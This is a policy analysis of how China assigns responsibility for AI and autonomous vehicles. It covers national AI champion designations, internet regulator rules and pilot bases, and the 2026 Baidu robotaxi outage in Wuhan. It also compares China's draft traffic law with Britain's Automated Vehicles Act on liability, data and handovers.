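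It is hard to tell how much of this influence came from the title. The subcommittee also includes research institutes and Peking University, which had no platform. A company with SenseTime's share of the market would probably have had a seat anyway. Larsen thinks the companies would have built similar platforms without the government's plan, as large technology firms did elsewhere.

The standards are also not necessarily binding. CSIS's *Coming into Focus*, a study of Chinese facial recognition rules, notes that industry standards do not have the force of law in China. Neither do Megvii's own guidelines, which call for accurate decisions and strict data protection. Breaking them would embarrass the company, but a regulator could act only under a law or regulation.

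### Where the binding duties come from

Those regulations came mostly from another part of the government. The science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, a time of heavy investment and little regulation. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then took over and issued a series of rules. These rules apply to a company because of the service it offers, whether or not it also runs an open innovation platform.

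The March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to disclose more about how they choose what people see, and to give users some control over it. The January 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes, require labels on generated content and real-name registration of users. In July 2023 the regulator and six other bodies issued interim measures for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Further labelling rules, in effect since September 2025, require both a visible notice and a tag hidden in the file.

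Companies also have to register their algorithms. The regulator recorded 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 a year earlier, so registration reaches far beyond the fifteen champions. It gives the state a list of providers and their services, which the platform scheme never did. The regulator's staff also learned from it what information was worth asking for.

Some of the rules are too vague to enforce, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" that Singer and Sheehan mention. The rules also use "safety" in a sense many readers would not expect. Until late 2022, Chinese officials mostly used the word to mean control of what people could read and see, and the regulator later paid close attention to politically sensitive questions when it audited chatbots. A model can pass such an audit and still give dangerous medical advice. Chinese experts close to the government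 have since begun to discuss larger risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and sixteen companies announced voluntary safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

The chosen firms also have duties that don't come from the designations. Trial measures now cover the ethics review of AI, and 中国科学院物理研究所's *清风物语* (2026), the staff bulletin of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, includes them. Cybersecurity law can also apply to any company that handles a lot of data. The authorities opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing firm without a platform designation, immediately after it listed its shares in the United States.

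Alibaba's designation did not prevent the authorities from fining it $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices during the campaign against technology companies that began in 2020. This is decent evidence that a favoured firm in China can still face consequences, at least from agencies that did not choose it. It is weaker evidence about accountability for safety, because the fine was for harm to competition and came during a political campaign. The government relaxed its approach to the whole industry when the economy slowed and ChatGPT made Chinese AI seem to lag.

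Baidu helped bring about that relaxation. The first draft of the generative AI measures, in April 2023, required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs. No developer could have done this, so the requirement would have been of little use for safety. Baidu had just released a chatbot to invited users, and it and other large companies quietly lobbied for changes. Academics argued for changes in public, and the final version adopted many of their suggestions. Nothing suggests that Baidu's title gave it more influence, and the softer rules also applied to its rivals.

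### Pilot bases in place of platforms

The science ministry's influence declined, and the status of the fifteen titles is unclear, since the ministry does not seem to have renewed them publicly or withdrawn them. The name has survived in other uses. In June 2025 the region of Guangxi issued its own guidance, 广西壮族自治区科学技术厅's *广西人工智能开放创新平台建设工作指引* (2025), which allows an AI open innovation platform to be a research institute, a joint innovation centre or a laboratory shared with a South-East Asian partner. A month later the state-owned operator China Mobile launched a national platform called the Huanxin Community. In *国家级AI平台“焕新社区”发布*, 杨 (2025) counts 274 open-source models on it and describes it as a project coordinated by the state body in charge of government-owned companies.

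Central policy has moved on to a different kind of institution, the national "pilot base", a shared site where companies can test an AI product between the laboratory and full-scale use. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", calls for these bases and aims to put AI into almost every industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, runs the programme with industry departments and local governments. In November 2025, its spokesperson presented the bases as a way to match industries with technology they can use (quoted in Liu, *Multiple regions across the country launch construction of national AI application pilot*). Reuters' *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry* reports that when a steel base opened in Nanjing in June 2026, there were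 already bases for electricity, finance and healthcare.

The earlier champions can join the national AI pilot bases without running them. GMT8 Press' *National level electricity artificial intelligence pilot base welcomes the first batch* (2026) reports that Huawei, Baidu and other firms moved into the power-sector base in March 2026. City News Service's *National AI Application Pilot Base Unveils Phased Achievements to Boost Public Health* (2026) describes a medical base in Shanghai led by a hospital. This is probably better for safety than a platform run by a technology company such as Tencent, which sells medical products itself, because a hospital has to deal with the consequences when the software is wrong.

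The six bases in Zhejiang province illustrate what the testing involves. *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026), a report by the provincial newspaper 浙江日报, gives the example of an algorithm said to spot early stomach cancer on a scan sooner than a doctor can. Buyers need to know whether it works, and whether it works on different patients and machines. The medical base is building a centre to find out, with nearly 300 senior hospital specialists from 64 fields writing and supervising the tests. At the petrochemical base, companies try out models in a working plant, but a person still carries out the final step.

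This is much closer to an independent check than anything in the 2019 guidance. But the medical base also runs an online catalogue, which the newspaper compares to a supermarket, where hospitals can apply to use products such as a medical model from the financial technology company Ant. A base that needs products for its catalogue may not want to fail too many of them. Beijing's medical base has a similar mixture of aims. Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026) includes market promotion among the obstacles the base is meant to remove.

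AI Plus also favors getting products into use. In it, the government promises new AI laws and better security assessments, but also asks officials to improve the "fault tolerance" of AI trials, which probably means not punishing people when an honest attempt fails. That is reasonable when a failure does little harm, such as a robot dropping a box in a training hall, but before a trial in a hospital, somebody has to decide who compensates a patient who is harmed.

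The bases are new, and the complaints about them so far are commercial. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, 徐 and 潘 (2026) find that many bases duplicate one another, lack good operating procedures and have no clear way to make money. They suggest bringing in specialist outside operators to improve the service. Such operators could also make the testing more independent, depending on who pays them.

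### Champions without the title

Other schemes now spread official recognition widely. Under a policy on AI in manufacturing, officials plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The industry ministry also runs open competitions for AI projects. Under the 2025 notice, 工业和信息化部办公厅's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), most provinces can put forward up to 50 projects each and should favour those with strong innovation, good commercial prospects and a clear benefit to the industry. A project can have one lead organisation and up to four partners. Naming a lead gives officials one organisation to contact, but recognition shared by a thousand firms is worth little to each, so the threat of losing it is weak.

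Commentators have also begun to use "national champion" more loosely. *China's AI Start-ups as National Champions*, a February 2026 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, applies the term to makers of AI chips and robots that the state supports through policy and public demand. According to War on the Rocks, provinces fund their own favoured firms to compete with those of neighbouring provinces, in a market of some 5,100 AI companies.

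DeepSeek succeeded without a platform designation. In 2024 it was a small, little-known start-up with ties to a hedge fund, and a year later it had one of the best models in the world. The ministry had not picked it to lead a field, and the firms it had picked did not build such a model first. DeepSeek did have some official support. Zhejiang had made it a "national high-tech enterprise" by December 2023, according to Lawfare, a status that brings tax relief, subsidies and research grants.

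The state took a closer interest in DeepSeek after the company succeeded. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screened its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that some employees had to hand in their passports. These measures protect secrets and talent but do not require anyone to test the models or explain a harmful answer. DeepSeek's duties over its chatbot's output come from the same generative AI rules that apply to Baidu.

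State investment may tie DeepSeek more closely to the government. According to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, a state-backed AI investment fund was reportedly finalising talks in 2026 to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Local governments and state-owned companies were already building DeepSeek's models into their work in 2025. If the fund invests, the state will be DeepSeek's part-owner, customer and regulator, though it has never published terms for the company like those it set for the fifteen platforms.

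## Who answered when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan?

The national champion title Baidu received in 2017 came with almost no safety terms, so other authorities had to respond when its driverless taxis failed on public roads. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of them stopped in traffic in Wuhan and stayed where they were. The police reported no injuries. Baidu lost its biggest robotaxi market for four months, and the government reportedly stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry. The city promised to publish what had gone wrong, but there is no sign that it has.

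### The evening of 31 March

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, ran its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving calls about its cars blocking the road, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes the cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

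Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes how Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped with him inside on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. His app kept showing the trip as active, and customer service did not pick up. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and was waiting for outside help. The trip, usually 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Baidu offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers, together worth about six dollars.

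Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, and by the early hours of 1 April they had everyone out.

Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. A traffic officer said at least 100 in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). An officer quoted by Financial News (2026) also gave a figure of around 100, but only for "our jurisdiction", so the total for the city may be higher. TechNode reported dozens, and Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reported hundreds. Baidu could establish the number from its own logs, but it does not seem to have done so publicly.

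There seems to be no official count of the collisions. TechNode mentions several rear-end crashes, and Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Passengers also had different experiences with the emergency buttons. TechNode reports that the buttons failed. One rider complained that the system hung up on him repeatedly and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another rider pressed the button and within seconds reached an agent who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let him get out, according to his account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). These accounts can all be true, because if a hundred cars call the same help desk at once, a few passengers get through and the rest do not. Whatever caused the failure, Baidu could decide in advance how many agents to have on duty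 for such a night.

### What made the cars stop?

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, which leaves most causes open. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software, because so many stopped at once. His view is consistent with the automated message that Lu heard and with the account of the officer in Financial News, who described signals to the cars cutting out simultaneously. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the outage, presents the loss of contact as established but gives no source. In its account, losing the connection to the cloud triggered a "minimal risk" strategy, under which each car stopped where it was.

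This is probably right, but it does not settle who was at fault. The connection could have failed because of a telecoms company, Baidu's own servers, a bad software update or an attack, and someone different would be to blame in each case. Whoever broke the connection, it was presumably Baidu that decided to let a car without one stop in a fast lane. Stopping may be the safest thing for a single car on a quiet street, but when a hundred cars stop on busy roads, each becomes an obstacle. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, and a draft national standard would require cars to handle a failed connection on their own.

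Baidu also had prior warning. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan and caused a traffic jam, and a map fault interrupted the service the following month, according to FintecDaily. These incidents would make ignorance a poor excuse by Thompson's standard.

### From a promised report to a permit freeze

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders across Wuhan, but it also told Wang that operations had resumed. It is also unclear whether Baidu withdrew the cars itself or the city ordered it to. This matters for accountability because only an order from the city would show an outside body imposing a consequence.

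The next day, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation was under way and that the authorities would publish its conclusions and the repairs Baidu had made. This was the right promise, because it would have given passengers and other robotaxi companies the same facts as the regulators.

Two weeks later, at a meeting on 14 April, officials from the national ministries of industry, public security and transport told local governments to inspect their own robotaxi trials and tighten supervision. *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), a report of the meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, refers to "recent safety events" and names no company. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that the ministries planned to have the technology's safety evaluated at the national, local and company levels.

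The public learned of the toughest measure from unnamed sources. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human to take over within set conditions. Without new permits, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carried the report. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the three ministries did not answer either agency's questions. Unless the government announced the freeze, it did not tell the public what companies had to do to end it.

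The government had frozen permits once before over Baidu's cars in Wuhan, from late 2024 until early 2025. Regulators imposed that freeze to calm residents who had protested because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and it had little to do with safety.

China began lifting its 2026 freeze on robotaxi permits in July, after an industry-wide review ended in late June. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Baidu rival, for trials in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reports that this permit covered only tests and that each city had to do its own safety review before allowing new trials. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also a Bloomberg report, notes that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the outage's cause.

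By then, Wuhan residents were posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. In early August people could order rides again in three districts, mostly in the suburbs. In one of them, Caidian, the app accepted orders but some riders waited a long time without getting a car.

In November, city officials told residents that Apollo Go was road-testing in one district to prepare for a commercial return in stages. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reports both this and the earlier partial return but does not reconcile the two. The August rides may have counted as part of a trial.

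FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs, and had not answered a news outlet's questions from 26 August. No official explanation seems to have appeared since. 焦作网's *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地* reports that in late November the government issued new rules for road tests, which cover the operator's safety duties, data retention, accident handling and remote monitoring. These rules could make the next investigation easier, but a report on the Wuhan stoppage is still needed.

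### Who paid for the outage?

Baidu lost a good deal from the outage. In August 2025, its chief executive, Robin Li, had announced that each robotaxi in Wuhan earned enough to cover its direct running costs. At their busiest, the cars there averaged 20 rides a day each. At that rate, Baidu would have lost about 240,000 rides for every hundred cars parked for four months, and hundreds of cars were off the road. Baidu's shares also fell by as much as 3.9 percent on the day of the Bloomberg report. The chief scientist of its driving division later left, though nothing shows that the outage was the reason.

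Baidu's robotaxi business kept growing outside Wuhan. In July, Hong Kong allowed Apollo Go to test cars on public roads with no one at the wheel (Global Times, *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system*, 2026). Tests on London's roads began at the end of that month. Fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent from the second quarter to the third. Baidu included the Shenzhen figure in its third-quarter results but did not mention Wuhan in the robotaxi section.

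The permit freeze also applied to companies not involved in the outage. Shares in the two largest rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, fell around 2 percent on the day the news came out, and neither company knew when it could get new permits. But both kept their existing services running, and Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in May that they had added hundreds of cars since the start of the year. According to an automatically generated summary of that article, Pony.ai added about 250 in the two months to late May, partly during the freeze. The companies may have been using permits they already held. According to 虎嗅网, Caixin also reported that several companies' expansion slowed. The freeze probably slowed the rivals' growth somewhat, but much less than one would expect from a nationwide freeze.

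Stopping everyone was reasonable if the regulators did not yet know why the cars had lost contact, because they could not rule out the same weakness in other fleets. But a general freeze is a poor penalty, since it would have held up a company that had spent heavily on backup connections as much as one that had spent nothing. Robotaxi companies could inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do, but they would first need to know what had failed at Baidu. The regulators may have told them privately during the review.

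### The user terms of August

On 18 August, during the partial return, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. According to FintecDaily, the company tells riders in the notice that the technology is still being tested and that it cannot guarantee that nothing bad will happen. Under the notice, anyone who orders a ride voluntarily accepts the known risks of network failure, lost communications, hacking and power cuts.

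The notice is partly useful, because passengers in Wuhan on 31 March would have benefited from knowing that a car could lose its connection and stop on a ring road. But riders have no control over Baidu's network and can avoid the risk only by not riding, so accepting it does not make anyone more careful. The notice would be more useful if it explained how to leave a stopped car safely and how soon help should arrive.

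It is uncertain how much the terms would protect Baidu in court. A judge might refuse to apply them to a passenger with serious injuries, and they cannot bind another driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi, because that driver never agreed to them. They could even hurt Baidu's defence, since a company that lists network failure as a known risk can hardly argue later that it was unforeseeable. The terms are more likely to discourage small claims, such as one for a missed train, where the passenger would not think it worth hiring a lawyer.

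### What San Francisco learned about Waymo

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a similar failure three months earlier. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, considers it the closest parallel to Wuhan.

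The city held a hearing on the incident on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its emergency management department, complained that police and rescue workers had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo has since updated its cars' software. Gioino reports no penalty for the blackout and notes that the United States has no federal law on the safety of self-driving vehicles.

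California acted more firmly later that year. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The order targeted the company and the type of road involved. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports that Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide and said there had been no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

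San Francisco residents could therefore find out what had set off the December failure, what the head of emergency management thought of it, and that Waymo had changed its software. People in Wuhan could learn from the police that there had been a system failure, but for anything more they depended on passengers, outside experts and officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Part of the difference is luck, since a blackout is much easier for the public to notice than a failed data link.

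The Chinese response was stronger in one respect: it better protected people from getting stuck on an elevated road that spring. Baidu's cars were off Wuhan's roads until the authorities had reviewed them, while Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco.

Neither company's safety statistics are much use for judging this kind of failure. On 17 November, Li told an audience at an APEC meeting that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). To check this, an outsider would need to know which accidents Baidu counts and which human drivers it uses for comparison. Waymo is more specific, reporting 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But a count of injuries would not include the failure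 on the night of 31 March, because no one was hurt.

### Did the title make any difference?

China was hard on its champion in the consequences of the outage, as Baidu lost its best city and its cars spent months under covers in car parks. But Baidu was protected from having to explain itself publicly. It kept the cause to itself, even though its rivals shared the punishment. For safety, the lack of a public explanation is the greater worry, because a regulator in London or Hong Kong that is considering Apollo Go's cars cannot look up what failed in Wuhan and has to ask Baidu or the Chinese authorities.

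The evidence can't show whether Baidu's title influenced officials to keep the findings private. They might have done the same for an ordinary company. Wuhan had supported the service for years and had its own reasons to avoid an embarrassing report, and the national government wants Chinese companies to beat Waymo abroad. The science ministry, which gave Baidu the title, was not among the three ministries at the April meeting.

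Isolating the effect of Baidu's title would require a similar outage at a company without one. The closest case is Hello, which began robotaxi trials in the city of Zhuzhou in August 2025. That December, one of its cars trapped a pedestrian underneath it. The service stopped, and the city's information line could not provide a restart date. Baidu's title evidently did not spare it a local suspension like Hello's. However, both national freezes that Bloomberg describes followed trouble with Baidu's cars, most likely because Baidu had by far the most visible fleet.

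### The four questions in Wuhan

Baidu was responsible for safety, and there is no sign that anyone disputed this. It ran the cars, the central system and the help desk, so passengers knew whom to call, though some calls went unanswered. Supporters of a single national champion would expect this clarity, but it came from Baidu running the whole service and would have been the same without champion status. The city's responsibility is less clear. It had allowed a large fleet onto fast roads, and no public document explains what it had asked Baidu to prove about a lost connection.

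The official checks were not very independent. Wuhan's transport bureau investigated a service that its own city had promoted, and the ministries asked local governments elsewhere to review trials that those governments had approved. The national review was further removed from Baidu, but its findings are not public either.

Baidu has the logs, and the investigators presumably obtained them. Bovens would count a private explanation to a regulator as accountability, so Baidu may well have accounted for itself to the authorities, though it has not done so to the people who were in the cars.

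Baidu lost income, Lu lost an evening, police officers spent the night rescuing passengers, and Baidu's rivals waited for permits. Drivers who ran into stopped robotaxis may have the hardest time, because without a published cause they would have to argue about fault with the company that holds the records. Under a draft traffic law that China's legislature took up in August, the manufacturer would be responsible for a car's traffic violations while it is driving itself.

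## Does a law that names the responsible company work better than choosing a champion?

Responsibility was clear in Wuhan only because Baidu happened to run the whole service. A general law can make it equally clear for any company, whether or not a government favours it. Such a law defines a role, such as making a self-driving car, and makes whoever fills it responsible, as nuclear law does with plant operators. China is drafting a law of this kind for automated driving, and Britain passed one in 2024. Both settle who must answer for a car's driving better than a champion's title does, but they may be less useful for establishing what the car was doing before a crash, because the company keeps the records.

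### Who answers for a violation in China

China's current traffic law took effect in 2004 and assumes that a person is driving. In August 2026 the government sent the legislature a complete revision, available in an unofficial translation as *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*. Articles 95 to 103 of the 170-article bill form a new chapter on automated vehicles. The law professor Zheng Zhifeng explains in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) that the chapter was added because it makes little sense to look for the driver's fault when the system is driving.

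The chapter separates automated driving, in which the system does all the driving under set conditions, from driver assistance, in which it does only part. If a car has only driver assistance, or its automated system is off, the ordinary rules apply and the driver is responsible. These rules cover most cars with either technology today. China News Service's *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”* (2026) describes how some carmakers have advertised driver assistance as automated driving and then, after an accident, blamed the user for not taking over in time. The draft would forbid such advertising.

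If a car runs a red light while driving itself, article 97 makes the manufacturer or importer answer to the police. A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with automated driving has to prove it. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it has the data and the person in the car usually does not.

Other articles require a new model to pass a qualified agency's test of whether it obeys traffic rules. After a crash, the police may retrieve the car's data, and the manufacturer must cooperate. The Ministry of Public Security, with other ministries, would assess the risks of automated systems. If a system is dangerous, the authorities must order the company to suspend or stop its use, and to recall or repair the cars as the law requires. Such an order would apply only to the system that failed, unlike the permit freeze after the Wuhan outage.

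The fines in the draft are small. A driver who stops in a traffic lane and causes a crash or other serious consequences would pay 200 to 500 yuan. At that rate, a hundred stopped robotaxis would cost a company at most 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. The Ministry of Public Security has yet to write the detailed rules for handling companies' violations, but a company would probably worry much more about a suspension than any traffic fine.

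The draft may also name the wrong company for robotaxis. It puts the duty on the manufacturer or importer, but the company that runs the service and writes the driving software may have bought its cars from someone else. For example, the participants in a national pilot scheme that began in 2024 were nine partnerships between a vehicle maker and a separate user. If a robotaxi blocks a road because its operator's servers fail, the carmaker may be able to prove little about the cause, and the chapter gives the operator no matching duty.

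None of this is law yet. The legislature held the first reading in August and took public comments until 26 September. More than 8,000 people sent in over 12,000 comments in the first week, according to China Youth Daily. The bill was not on the agenda of the next session, according to 第一财经's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026). In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer expects the bill to pass after three readings, which would leave two more. The bill's effective date is still blank.

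### Paying the victim is a separate matter

Article 97 covers violations, which lead to penalties. It does not make the manufacturer pay for every crash. Compensation falls under articles 91 and 93, which apply to all vehicles.

Under article 91, the insurer pays first, up to the limit of the compulsory policy. In a crash between two motor vehicles, the side at fault pays the rest, and if both are at fault, they share it in proportion to their fault. If a car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, "the motor vehicle party" pays the rest. It pays less if the pedestrian was at fault, and no more than 10 percent if it was not at fault itself.

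The draft does not define the motor vehicle party for a car that is driving itself. It could be the owner, the person in the driver's seat or the company whose software was steering. Courts would probably start with the owner, who is easiest to find. An owner who thinks the system caused the crash could then turn to article 93, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective vehicles and parts. But article 93, unlike article 97, does not require the company to prove its innocence. The owner may therefore have to show that the software was defective without having seen its records.

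The draft extends compulsory insurance to automated vehicles and leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. Those details could help victims a lot, for example by requiring the insurer to pay regardless of who was driving and then recover the money from the manufacturer.

### What the car has to do when something fails

A law that names a company also needs a standard to judge the company by. China's is GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard. The authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself but a person must take over when asked. The standard requires an automated system to drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human, and the manufacturer must manage the system's safety from design until long after the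 sale.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the main requirements to Xinhua. When a system can't continue safely, it has to carry out a "minimal risk strategy". The car should aim to stop out of the way of traffic, at the roadside if it is Level 3 or in a safe area if it is Level 4. A Level 4 car may not rely on a driver in the car to help.

This is the most important rule for lost connections. A robotaxi that loses contact with its operator and stops in the fast lane has not reached a safe area, whatever caused the failure. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* reports that the proposed version of the standard also limited what remote staff may do for a Level 4 car and required companies to monitor the link to them. A company can still argue that its cars had nowhere safe to go. That might be true on an elevated ring road with no hard shoulder, but somebody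 would then have to explain why the cars were there without a better plan.

Sidley, a law firm, says the proposal uses many terms, such as "reasonable" and "sufficient", without defining them, and notes that the Level 4 section is much shorter and less specific than the Level 3 section. China approves each new model before sale, so vague wording gives officials a lot of discretion. They can interpret "sufficient" generously for a company they favour. A general law does not remove favouritism, but it lets critics compare the decision with the text of the law.

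### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to a role rather than a type of business. Before a car may drive itself, a company, such as the carmaker or the software developer, must agree to be its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. The government must be satisfied that the company is of good repute, has enough money and can do the job. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the Chinese standard.

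The Act creates a second role for journeys where nobody on board is expected to take over, as in a robotaxi. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. This duty would have applied to the riders in Wuhan who could not reach the help desk. One firm can hold both roles, but if two firms share the work, the Act, unlike the Chinese draft, gives each of them a duty.

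If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", does not commit a driving offence. The government can instead fine the company, order it to correct the fault or put things right for those affected, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Companies also have a duty of candour, which means they must be open with the regulator even when the facts hurt them. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false or misleading information, and a more serious crime if someone is killed or badly injured as a result. Senior managers can be prosecuted too. For a company that fears damage to its reputation more than a fine, the threat of prosecution is a much stronger reason to disclose bad news than a general instruction to cooperate.

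Finally, the Act provides for statutory inspectors, who work much like air accident investigators. Their job is to find the causes of an incident and ways to prevent another, not to assign blame. An engineer may talk more freely to them than to a police officer, and their findings can help companies that weren't involved in the incident.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the same Act. The authorisation system is therefore about as untested as the Chinese bill, although Parliament has passed the Act and the Chinese bill is not yet law.

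### A crash three seconds after a handover

Both laws are hardest to apply when control passes from the car to the driver just before a crash. In an invented example, a privately owned Level 3 car is driving itself at 90 km/h on an expressway at night. A road crew has stopped a van in the lane without putting out warning signs, and the car's map does not show the roadworks. Three seconds before it would hit the van, the car signals the driver to take over. The driver grabs the wheel with one second left, which switches the system off. The car hits a worker standing behind the van.

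At 90 km/h the car covers 25 metres a second, so the request came 75 metres before the impact. Hard braking from that speed takes about 45 metres on a dry road. That left the driver 30 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to look up, understand the situation and press the brake. Few people could do that after several minutes of not driving.

Yet the car's log records the system as off at the moment of impact. Under the Chinese draft, a car with its automated system off is an ordinary car, and the driver is responsible. The police could instead decide that the violation was the failure to slow down in time, which happened while the system was on. The manufacturer would then be responsible and would have to prove that the system had nothing to do with the violation. The outcome therefore depends on which moment the police consider, and the draft does not specify one. Nor does it specify who has to prove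 that the system was on.

A short rule could deal with this by treating the system as active for a fixed time after it signals for help. American crash-reporting rules already take a similar approach by requiring companies to report serious crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before.

The Chinese standard would supply some of the evidence. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over, using at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. The records can help establish whether the driver was alert or asleep, which could support either a defence or a conviction. But each round of monitoring may last up to 30 seconds, so the records may not show that the driver had just nodded off. This car would travel 750 metres in that time.

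In Britain, the late request would count against the company. The Act requires a car that asks for a handover to allow enough time, to keep driving safely in the meantime, and to cope safely if the person does not respond. Three seconds is very unlikely to be enough. The driver stays protected from prosecution until the handover period ends or they take control. Since this driver did take control, a prosecutor could still look at the last second, but with so little time it would be difficult to show that the driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

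The injured worker is in a reasonable position under both laws. In China, the worker can claim from the compulsory insurance and then from the motor vehicle party without proving whether the system was on. In Britain, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when a car that was driving itself caused or partly caused the accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was liable. Any dispute about the software is therefore left to the insurer, which can afford experts, rather than the worker.

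| | China's draft law | Britain's Acts |
|---|---|---|
| To penalise the driver | The police must treat the car as an ordinary one at the relevant moment | The prosecutor must show careless driving after the driver took control |
| To penalise the company | The police must treat the system as active; the company must then prove that it was not involved | The regulator must show that the car broke a traffic rule or a condition of its authorisation |
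| To compensate the worker | Nobody has to prove that the system was on | The worker must show that the car, driving itself, helped to cause the accident, or that the driver was negligent |
| To make the manufacturer pay in the end | The owner or insurer must normally show a defect | The insurer must show that the manufacturer was liable |

### The company has the logs

Almost every row of that table depends on the car's data. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre in Beijing, argues in National Business Daily's *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理”* (2026) that naming the responsible party is only a first step. Ji says later rules need to specify what a car records, including whether the system was on, when the driver took over and what signals went to the brakes and steering, and that nobody should be able to alter the records. Ji also thinks the side with more information should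 carry more of the burden of proof, which would extend the principle of article 97 to the cases it leaves out.

A company can get around a clear rule without forging records. It may have designed the log to record only the system's last state, or it may have the only software that can read it. Its engineers may also give an honest explanation of what "off" means that happens to suit the company.

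In the worst case, the company does not produce the data. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers that it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. Unlike most people who have been in a crash, the victims had the money and patience for a case that took years.

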